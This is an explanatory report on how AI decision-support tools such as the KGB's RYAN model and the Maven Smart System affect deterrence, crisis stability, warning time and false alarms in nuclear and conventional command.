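# AI decision-support systems and deterrence in nuclear and conventional command

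## Deterrence, command and decision support: the basic ideas

Military decision-support systems are computer programs that gather, interpret or rank information and options for a human decision-maker. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, mainly to warn of missile attack. Newer versions use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in satellite images, combine reports from many sensors, forecast a rival's next move or draft courses of action for a commander. Some are used in conventional (non-nuclear) operations and others in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, support a decision and carry orders to nuclear forces.

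Nuclear-armed states try to avoid war with one another through deterrence, which means persuading rivals that an attack would fail or do the attacker more harm than good. Specialists disagree about how AI affects deterrence. AI tools could give leaders better information and keep them from mistaking an exercise for an attack, but the tools could also rush or mislead leaders, or help a rival find the weapons needed for retaliation. Much of the argument rests on theory, surveys and simulations because evidence from real nuclear crises is scarce, as Zatsepina (2026) acknowledges in *Waltzing into uncertainty*.

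### Threats and assurances

To deter is to discourage someone from an action through fear of its consequences. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished this from what he named "compellence", a threat meant to make an adversary do something. A state that wants to deter can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely, leaving the first move to its adversary, while a state that wants to compel has to move first, set a deadline and make clear how much compliance is enough. Schelling observed that the Western garrison in West Berlin left no doubt about what it would resist. If it had pushed into East Berlin to make Soviet forces give way, they would have had no obvious way to tell where the advance would stop.

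Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation for an attack, while deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail. The Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025) traces both definitions to 1960. A nuclear missile aimed at a city is a means of punishment, and an air defence network is mostly a means of denial. According to *Beyond deterrence* (2023), denial has some practical advantages because a state can show its defences in exercises but can hardly demonstrate its willingness to punish in advance, and the defences remain useful if deterrence fails.

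Whichever form it takes, a deterrent threat needs capability, meaning the forces to carry it out, and credibility, which is how likely the target thinks the threat is to be carried out. Defense Priorities (2025), a US think tank, adds a condition that public discussion often omits, an implicit assurance that the target will not suffer if it holds back. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes "and if you stop I won't", because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Schelling makes the same point in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, where he argues that the adversary has to understand which behaviour brings violence and which averts it.

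Credibility is the harder part when a state promises to fight for another. Few people doubt that a country would defend its own territory, but Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt that America would launch missiles to defend France. States therefore try to make such threats believable, often by giving up their freedom to back down. In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) describes an assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more believable can make the promise of restraint less believable. His cases, which concern pressure on South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran over their nuclear programmes, are mostly compellence, so they apply to deterrence only by analogy. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* also treats believable restraint as half of successful coercion, and links it to the threatening state's power and its reputation for holding back.

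The dilemma applies fairly directly to military AI. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that speed and autonomy could make a threatened punishment more credible because the target would be less able to thwart it. The same qualities weaken the assurance if the target doubts that anyone could halt the punishment in time.

### A crisis between two states

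Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, confront each other over a third country. A's leaders can strike B's nuclear forces now, or wait. We can score each outcome by the damage to A, with 0 for no nuclear war and 100 for a first strike by B. If A strikes first, the damage it suffers depends on how many of B's weapons survive to hit back.

If B keeps many of its weapons on submarines that A cannot find, B has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Suppose A would suffer damage of 100 if B struck first, and 90 from B's retaliation if A struck first. If A's leaders assign probability *p* to an attack by B, the expected damage from waiting is 100 × *p*, so striking first looks better only when *p* is above 0.9. If A could instead find and destroy nearly all of B's weapons, and the few survivors would do damage of only 30,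 striking first would look better whenever *p* was above 0.3.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out moral restraint, limited strikes and other options leaders might try. But it illustrates crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. B's leaders can make the same calculation about A. If both forces are vulnerable, A's suspicion gives B a reason to strike early, which gives A more reason to be suspicious. This is why Schelling thought assurance mattered so much in deterring surprise attack. An enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more incentive to launch the attack the threat was meant to prevent, and to launch it sooner.

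A second-strike capability requires more than a large arsenal. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) rebutted a journalist's claim that ten bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He calculated that each bomber, even if dispersed and sheltered, would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it. He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, "make and communicate the decision to retaliate", reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences and destroy its target. The third hurdle concerns command, since even a force that survives will not deter an enemy who knows that it will receive no order to retaliate.

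A state with vulnerable weapons can also keep retaliation possible by launching on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons on evidence of an incoming attack, before it lands. In the example, B's missiles would leave their silos while A's were still in flight, and the damage A could expect from striking first would rise back towards 90. However, B would depend on its warning being right. This also creates a risk for A, whose leaders must now allow for the chance that B launches by mistake, and that raises their *p*. The time for judgement is also very short. The retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that such scenarios may leave leaders mere minutes, while other scenarios would allow days or weeks.

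Both quantities in the sum are estimates, and decision-support software can alter either. A program that helped A locate B's submarines would lower the losses A could expect from striking first, and Shanahan regards this as an especially destabilising use of AI. Intelligence software can change the estimate of *p*. If it wrongly raised that estimate from 5 to 40 per cent, it could start a war between states where the threshold is 30 per cent, but would change nothing where the threshold is 90. A program that corrected a mistaken estimate of 40 per cent to 5 could prevent the war in the first case. The software's effect therefore depends heavily on the two states' military forces.

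### From sensor to order

Six stages link an event to a military response. In a suspected missile attack, the first is sensing, in which satellites and radars detect heat or a moving object. Fusion then combines their reports into one picture and determines whether two signals come from one missile or two. Assessment interprets that picture as an attack, a test, a space launch or an equipment fault. Staff then prepare options, each with the forces it would use and its likely consequences. A person with the authority to choose among them makes the decision. Finally, the order goes out in a form that crews can verify as genuine.

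US doctrine divides the work slightly differently. It calls the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations nuclear command and control, and reserves NC3 for the means of exercising it. Shanahan describes five functions of command. Situation monitoring covers roughly the chain's first three stages, planning prepares options in advance, decision-making includes review and consultation, and force direction carries out the decision, including any order to stop. Force management, which includes training and maintenance, goes on continuously. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. Conventional commanders work through the same six stages, but usually many times a day and with the decision delegated far down the ranks.

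Software provides decision support when nothing further happens unless a person acts. A system that recommends a strike is supporting a decision if an officer must approve the strike before any order goes out. If the strike goes ahead unless the officer objects in time, the action is automated. The same distinction applies to actions other than weapons release. Software that raised a missile force's alert level by itself would be taking automated action, and a rival might well notice the change.

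Even when a human makes the decision at the fifth stage, the four stages before it can be heavily automated. Nobody inspects every raw radar return. When a program discards a signal as noise, the leader never considers that signal and may not learn that it was discarded. Shanahan's main concern is that even if a state keeps AI out of its formal nuclear command system, AI in neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems can shape what nuclear decision-makers believe, and they may not know it.

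### Rules, classifiers and language models

"AI" covers programs that fail in different ways. The oldest kind, rule-based automation, follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as to report a launch if a heat source of a certain brightness rises along a certain path. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from a US think tank, describes missile early warning as rule-based, with human operators validating what the system reports. A rule-based system always produces the same output from the same input, so engineers can trace a mistake to a particular rule. But it can fail in situations nobody foresaw, when a harmless event satisfies the rule or an attack does not.

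A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples rather than following rules written by engineers. The examples might be perhaps thousands of images of trucks and mobile missile launchers, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until it sorts them well. The classifier typically outputs a score, and someone has to choose the score at which an analyst receives an alert. A lower threshold catches more launchers but also mistakenly flags more trucks. Classifiers tend to fail on inputs unlike their training examples, such as a new pattern of camouflage or a decoy built to fool them. Mishra and Reiner point out that military training data are limited compared with commercial data. There are no real examples of a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to rely on test launches and simulations.

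Large language models are trained on enormous collections of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. They can summarise a hundred intelligence reports or argue for one option over another. That breadth makes their errors harder to catch. A false statement can be as fluent as a true one, a rephrased question can bring a different answer, and a summary can leave out the one report that mattered. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that even the most advanced models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens the objection about brittleness more than the one about opacity, because a staff officer still has no reliable way to trace a recommendation to what produced it.

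Distinguishing the kinds also helps in assessing claims about what states already do. Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. In the same month, Mishra and Reiner wrote that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. Much of the disagreement is about definitions, since Mishra and Reiner include rule-based programs and Shanahan appears to mean newer methods. But in its 2025 statement to Congress, which Mishra and Reiner quote, US Strategic Command described opportunities to bring AI and machine learning into the architecture of nuclear systems. On that evidence, Shanahan's claim was too strong, at least for the United States.

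### Beliefs about decisions that outsiders cannot see

Deterrence aims to influence an adversary's choices, so it depends on what each side believes about how the other makes decisions. In a concept for deterrence operations written during the Iraq war, the US Department of Defense explicitly assumed that the actions to be deterred result from deliberate decisions and "not from automatic responses", and that those decisions rest on how leaders perceive the value and likelihood of different outcomes. It also conceded that the United States may be unable to tell whether deterrence was the reason for an adversary's restraint.

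Rivals can photograph missile silos and count submarines in port, but they have no comparable view of software. A warning centre looks the same from orbit whether its computers run rules from the 1980s or a model installed last week, and an update can change how a system ranks threats without moving any weapons. Lonergan distinguishes the opacity of the models' reasoning, which even their engineers struggle to follow, from the secrecy around proprietary models and training data. Both make it harder for an adversary to judge capability, intent and credibility. She also sees a benefit, because deterrence should fail less often if reliable algorithms give states a more accurate view of each other's forces and intentions.

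The two effects can occur separately. A could install software that made its leaders better informed and slower to panic, but B would be reassured only if it learned of the system and believed what it heard, perhaps because A had sent a signal too costly to fake. B could also believe A has a system that it does not have. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is adding AI to nuclear command, or considering reducing human oversight, could be destabilising.

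Zatsepina argues that differences in doctrine make such misreadings more likely, because software built around one state's idea of deterrence may misinterpret a state with a different one. In Russian doctrine, "strategic deterrence" is a continuous activity, in peace and in war, that combines military and non-military measures. A Western program designed on the assumption that deterrence ends once shooting starts might therefore classify a limited Russian strike, intended as a warning, as the start of a larger campaign. Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about what Russia has built into its nuclear command. She defines strategic stability as the absence of incentives for both nuclear first use and arms racing. She also lists stabilising uses of AI, including more reliable threat detection and help with checking arms control agreements, but expects mistrust between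 the nuclear powers to outweigh them.

The Pentagon's assumption that adversaries act deliberately still formally holds as long as a human makes the decision. But software now does part of the deliberation, using criteria that the other side does not know and the leader may not know either. A state that threatened to launch automatically would publicly abandon the assumption. It would then have to convince its rival that the automatic system existed and would not launch if the rival did nothing.

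## Where AI is used in nuclear and conventional command

### RYAN, a Cold War precedent

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence and security service, began running a computer model to warn the country's leaders when the United States might be tempted to strike first. The programme's name, RYAN or VRYAN, abbreviates the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Much of what is publicly known about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviewed US intelligence for the White House. The board worked from secret reports about the model and did not know which individual data went into it.

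According to those reports, the database held 40,000 weighted elements, which reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret data on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The program reduced all this to one score, Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB experts thought a score of 60 made the country safe from a first strike, though they would have preferred the margin that 70 gave, and they treated 40 as the threshold of dangerous inferiority. The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, received a monthly report. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

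The score measured relative power, and KGB analysts treated a low score as a warning only because they assumed that the United States might well attack if it had decisive superiority. The score could drop because Soviet currency reserves shrank or American industry grew, even if American intentions had not changed.

The KGB's way of gathering evidence added a second problem. In May 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a KGB conference that the new US administration was preparing for war, and he made strategic military intelligence the service's top priority. A special institute had to prepare the first instructions for KGB stations abroad by November, although its staff asked for more time. Some field officers reportedly thought the rush produced poorly conceived requirements. According to Unredacted (2014), a blog about declassified documents, a telegram of February 1983 gave the London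 station a "permanent operational assignment to uncover NATO preparations" for a nuclear missile attack. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) later catalogued what officers should look for. It contains 292 indicators, some of them about the White House parking lot, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

Orders like these assume that preparations are under way, which is what they are meant to test. An officer told to uncover preparations will report a full car park, but headquarters cannot judge the report's significance without a record of how often the car park fills up in an ordinary week. Many senior KGB specialists in US affairs apparently had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views, but the stations still had to answer the questions that headquarters sent. The Advisory Board did not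 know the model's individual elements, so it could not trace how much field reports changed the score. There is therefore good evidence that the collection was biased, but bias in the score is only likely.

RYAN was strictly decision support, since a falling score did not automatically trigger any action. The board could not establish how much RYAN influenced the Politburo. It found no evidence of contingency plans based on the system, although a partly censored passage refers to a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. The board suspected that a numerical answer appealed to the leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. The fear behind the programme was probably real. In a later historical study, the CIA (1997) judged that observers who took the Soviet war scare as genuine were closer to the truth than those who dismissed it as disinformation.

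### The command chain in 2025 and 2026

The evidence about current systems varies widely in quality. Official statements show what a government wants others to believe about its plans. In documented deployments, the system is named and its users can be identified. Outside analysts also draw inferences from contracts, technical journals or visible hardware, but no official has confirmed their conclusions.

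At the sensing stage, missile warning has long used rule-based systems. A newer, documented application is in conventional intelligence, where US forces use computer vision on a large scale to find and label objects in drone and satellite images.

The best-documented case of data fusion close to nuclear warning is Pathfinder, a system at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America. Mishra and Reiner describe how it combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that previously fed separate systems, so that operators can assess threats faster. The deployment is documented, though the description goes back to a news report from March 2021. They also credit machine learning with recognising possible signs of attack. But combining sensor reports is different from judging whether they amount to an attack, and the claim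 that AI already makes that judgement at NORAD is an inference by outside observers.

There is less public evidence of AI use closer to the decision itself. In 2025, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces, described opportunities for AI to Congress, but these were still plans. STRATCOM said that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", but it still needed data scientists who could work at several levels of classification, and it wrote of bridging "the gap toward adopting" the technology. This was still a change in tone, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review had not mentioned AI directly, as Mishra and Reiner point out.

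Later statements go a little further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Nominee Wants More B-21s* cites an official statement that STRATCOM is developing software described as "an automated and AI-ready capability". Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* reported that Admiral Richard Correll, who now commands STRATCOM, told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems. Correll listed these as parallel efforts, so his remark does not establish that the AI is going into NC3.

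The decision to use nuclear weapons remains with the president. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes a policy statement in the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use.

The armed forces are slowly replacing the equipment that would carry the order. Many NC3 components were built on analogue technology and are only now being converted to digital systems. Hays expects the conversion to make NC3 faster and more resilient, but also to create new vulnerabilities to cyberattack. Digital systems also make it easier to add AI later. STRATCOM formally leads the NC3 enterprise, but responsibility for the work is still divided among several organisations, which may make it hard even for officials to keep track of where AI has been added.

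Claims about AI are also common in the routine upkeep of weapons and equipment, which supports all these stages. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists areas where AI "may have been and are being integrated" into US nuclear forces. They include diagnostics for a communications terminal that serves aircrews, maintenance of the B-52H bomber and management of the warhead stockpile. The list mixes confirmed and suspected uses, so each one needs to be checked separately. These uses are also only indirectly connected to a launch decision. A wrong maintenance forecast could put a terminal out of service, which would matter for retaliation, but it would not create a false report of an attack.

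### China, India and the other nuclear states

China publishes little about how it commands its nuclear forces. In a November 2025 white paper, its government listed strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities it was building. In the same paper, it called for human control over "relevant weapon systems" that use AI. As Saalman reports them, neither statement identifies a nuclear system that uses AI.

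Other claims about China's use of AI in nuclear command are mostly inferences. According to an American study that Saalman cites, nuclear orders would probably go directly from China's Central Military Commission to the launch units, and China has a growing network of radars and warning satellites. AI would help sort the data from such a network, but that does not show that China has installed it. Saalman writes in her summary that China "has integrated" decision-making and situational-awareness functions in radars, early-warning platforms and bombers, but in her introduction she describes the systems she surveyed as "thought to incorporate AI". The weaker wording is safer because much of the evidence comes from technical, media and industry reports.

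Chinese academic writing is better evidence of what experts there hope for and fear. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rivals do not trust each other. It also reported Chinese and Russian concern that American technology for tracking mobile missile launchers would threaten their ability to retaliate. But Chinese authors draw on Western publications about American systems, so Western analysts who cite them as a guide to Chinese programmes may partly be relying on Western accounts of American ones.

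Under an official 2003 statement, only the Political Council of India's Nuclear Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, can order a nuclear strike. India has said much less about AI in that structure. A 2022 report from its Department of Defence Production covers military AI from autonomous vehicles to supply chains, but Saalman found that the word "nuclear" does not appear in it. She found indications of AI in the production of nuclear-capable missiles such as the Agni and Prithvi, and in software for managing the machinery of new warships, but neither use is evidence of AI in warning or launch decisions.

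Saalman's survey leaves out Russia, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan, and she notes that country-by-country mapping remains limited. Writing on Russia often starts with Perimeter, a Cold War system for ordering retaliation after an attack on the leadership, but its existence does not show that Russia uses modern AI in nuclear command. Britain and France joined the United States in 2022 in promising human control over nuclear decisions, but that promise does not specify what software interprets the intelligence beforehand. For all four states, a claim that AI is already used in nuclear command should count as an inference by outsiders until a government or a reliable document names a system. Because of secrecy, the lack of public evidence does not show that no such systems exist.

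### Maven Smart System

The evidence is much firmer for conventional command. Maven Smart System, built mainly by the American data company Palantir, is the US armed forces' main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to develop software that could detect and track objects in surveillance footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reconstructs how the platform works from official demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents.

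In 2024, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources. Targeting data include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written documents. Analysts used to gather these from disconnected systems, sometimes as printouts, but Maven puts them on one map. A computer-vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target, and a person checks the label. When the user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare their distance, fuel needs and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. A single interface can therefore handle five of the six stages in the command chain, from fusion to the order.

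Language models, which arrived later, let analysts ask questions in ordinary language, request possible courses of action or look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency claimed that this made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but CSIS gives no measurements to support the claim. Maven's language model was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon required its suppliers to remove Claude from their defence products. A replacement might summarise or rank the same evidence differently, and a rival would not see the change from outside.

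Use of Maven has grown quickly. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief has said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). NATO allies also use it. In December, Poland gave Palantir a $300 million contract for decision-making software across its armed forces (Udinmwen, 2026, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*).

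The official figures on targeting speed come from exercises and the 2026 war with Iran. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

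These numbers are good evidence that Maven is heavily used, but weaker evidence of what it adds, because the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, munitions and political decisions. They also don't show how often the software or its users misidentified a target. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but counting users, staff and targets cannot test that claim.

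In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) cites a former senior defence official who thought the new status could move Maven from a platform that shares information towards one that runs command and control. CSIS describes demonstrations in which a user orders a strike from inside the software, which suggest that this distinction was already unclear. The Pentagon declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about the transfer of responsibility for Maven, citing operational security.

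### How conventional tools reach nuclear decisions

STRATCOM relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, and that agency also serves conventional forces. Shanahan worried about this kind of indirect route.

Public evidence places Maven close to this route. When Palantir won its main Maven contract in 2024, its executives told reporters that the work would initially cover five commands, according to DefenseScoop. One was the paired headquarters of US Northern Command and NORAD, where officers assess warnings of missile attack. US Space Command has Maven in its operations centre, and General Stephen Whiting said it helps track adversaries' space forces, Defense Daily reported. These company and official statements describe where the software is, but they do not show that missile-warning data pass through it.

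STRATCOM's own use is less certain. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the military uses Maven "in every combatant command, or regional theater". STRATCOM is a combatant command but has no region. It is reasonable to infer that STRATCOM uses Maven, but this wording does not show whether it does so for nuclear planning.

Suppose a classifier supporting a conventional operation flags several trucks as mobile missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst looks at the image and accepts the label. The regional command writes in its daily report that the rival's launchers are dispersing, and an intelligence agency condenses the report into a line for national leaders. That line probably omits the classifier's confidence score and may not mention that a classifier made the identification. If a second agency has written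 its own report from the same detection, the leaders may think they have two independent sources.

Counting the same detection twice can cause a large error. In the earlier example of states A and B, suppose A's leaders put the chance of an attack by B at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19, and a report of dispersal is three times as likely if B is preparing to attack as if it is not. One such report should raise the odds to 3 to 19, a chance of about 14 per cent. If A's leaders count the detection twice, they triple the odds again to 9 to 19, or about 32 per cent. Where B's forces were vulnerable, striking first looked better to A above 30 per cent, so the double counting would be enough to make A favour a first strike.

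In that example, people handled the information at every step, and NC3 contained no AI. US policy requires a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing" a presidential decision on nuclear use, but it is unclear whether that covers an analyst checking a yellow box in a conventional theatre. Better software in the same reporting chain could also prevent the mistake. A system that kept every report linked to its original image would expose the duplicate, and one that compared the trucks' movements with those of previous years might identify a routine exercise.

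## Warning time, decision time and false alarms

Analysts can trace a duplicated report back to the original image if they have several days, but after a satellite warning of a missile launch they may have only minutes. Much of the worry about AI in nuclear command is about how it would affect that time.

### From launch to impact

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. A missile from a submarine near the American coast takes about half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The primer cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

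The warning comes from two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missiles in mid-flight (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, worked out how the remaining time would be spent if Russian ICBMs were on their way and the president chose to launch on warning (Blair, 2019, *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*).

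| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US satellite detects the rocket plumes |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report how confident they are that missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and computers update the predicted targets |
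| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves their identity, and the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and prepare the missiles |
| 22–27 | US ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

In Blair's timeline, detection, assessment and briefing take the first ten minutes. Sending the order, checking it and launching the missiles from their silos take another ten. If the first warheads explode at minute 27, the president has seven minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two or three minutes at best. The estimates may differ because Blair's timeline has the president start deliberating before radars have confirmed the attack. A president who waited until minute 15 for that confirmation would have two minutes left.

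Software could most obviously shorten the three minutes between detection and the first assessment. If it made that assessment instantly, the president would have ten minutes instead of seven. It could do less to speed up detection by radar, because radars cannot detect a warhead until it rises above the horizon. It also would not make advisers answer the telephone faster, and Blair notes that some have failed to join the conference in time during exercises and real events. The steps after the decision are also hard to shorten. A 1975 RAND study, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that US missiles would need about seven minutes to reach high altitude after the president's decision.

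A submarine attack would leave no time for deliberation, because the first warheads could arrive after 15 minutes and the same procedure takes 20 even without it. Hart and Goldwater, two US senators, reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that these warheads could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts. Commanders would therefore try to get bombers and airborne command posts off the ground long before they were sure of an attack.

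American submarines at sea have more time. In Blair's timeline they begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already exploded in the United States. The president is rushed because the silos are vulnerable and because an attack could kill him or cut communications with the forces. A state whose weapons and command system could survive an attack would have much less reason to decide in seven minutes.

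Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) wrote *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* after Congress asked for ways to give the president more time. They list better warning sensors and clearer displays among the possible remedies, but their main recommendations also include well-prepared advisers, more survivable forces and communications, and better intelligence before any missile launch. They point out that a president can always choose not to launch, but advise against giving up the option of a prompt launch because, they argue, it complicates an enemy's planning and so helps to deter an attack.

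### Two effects called compression

Writers on military AI often warn of "compressed timelines", but they use the phrase for two effects that can pull in opposite directions. A simple sum separates them:

time to decide = time until the deadline − time for analysis − time to carry out the order

AI can shorten the time needed to analyse a warning. If the deadline for responding stays the same, leaders have more time to decide. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that faster recognition of a launch could "buy back time" and let leaders reason deliberately instead of making a snap judgement.

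AI can also bring the deadline closer. Suppose state A expects to lose its main air bases six hours after state B begins a conventional offensive. A needs three hours to work out what is happening and one hour to carry out a response, which leaves two hours to decide. Software that cuts the analysis to one hour would give A's leaders four hours to decide. But if B uses similar software to plan and direct its strikes, A's bases might last only two and a half hours. A's leaders would then have 30 minutes to decide, less than the two hours they had before either side used the software.

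This second effect applies mainly to conventional war and does not shorten an ICBM's 30-minute flight. Horowitz writes that it could still affect nuclear forces, because leaders who feared losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision might adopt launch on warning or authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. But he notes that nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat and for decisions under stress, which gives some reason to doubt this. He concedes that this reason is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems.

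Leaders who get earlier warning may not use the extra time to think. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school, points out that software can speed up detection much more than the interpretation of a rival's intentions. A government that gets an earlier warning may raise its alert level before it knows what the warning means. The rival may mistake that precaution for preparation to attack, and raise its own alert level in response. The commentary suggests asking before each step whether others can see it and whether the government can reverse it.

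There is still a substantial case for better warning. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in 2021 that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, partly by improving what leaders know in a crisis. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives examples. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect when a sensor's readings suggest it is broken. These tools would help stop false alarms before they reached a leader, without requiring anyone to delegate a decision. They would also give a rival little reason to feel threatened.

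### Horowitz on time, uncertainty and confidence

Horowitz thinks the optimists and the pessimists could each be right at different times. He starts from the gap between how well a technology works and how well its users think it works. In an early period of hype, users trust it too much and stop looking for its mistakes, a tendency known as automation bias. After accidents and disappointments, they may trust it too little, even as it improves. With enough experience, their trust comes to match its performance, which he calls calibration.

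In the first period, officers might believe a false warning because a computer produced it, while in the second they might ignore a program that correctly identified the warning as false. Horowitz thinks the first is more dangerous for stability. He adds that a little too much distrust may be useful in missile warning because it guards against relying on the machine.

The risks a state will accept also depend on its confidence in its nuclear forces. A government that is sure it could retaliate after an attack has little to gain from unreliable automation, but one that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes may accept a higher risk of error in return for speed. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to do so than the United States. He also expects authoritarian rulers who distrust their own officers to find automation more appealing.

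The American record so far is consistent with Horowitz's argument. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon's use of AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But the Pentagon might favor those uses simply because they are easier, and Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to test the theory.

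His third period may also be difficult to reach in nuclear warning. People learn how far to trust a weather forecast because they see the weather the next day. Warning crews can get similar feedback on how well a program detects launches, since many countries test and fire missiles, but not on how well it recognises a nuclear attack on their own country, because none has happened. Users might become well calibrated about detecting launches and then place the same trust in the program's ability to recognise an attack, without the evidence to justify it.

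### How much an alarm should change a leader's mind

Even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and on days without an attack it gives a false alarm 1 time in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. About 91 per cent of its alarms would then be false.

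Over ten million days there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and give about 1,000 false alarms. Of roughly 1,100 alarms, 99 would be real, so an alarm means a 9 per cent chance of attack. This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The probability before the evidence arrives is called the prior.

| Prior chance of attack | False-alarm rate | Chance of attack after an alarm |
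|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
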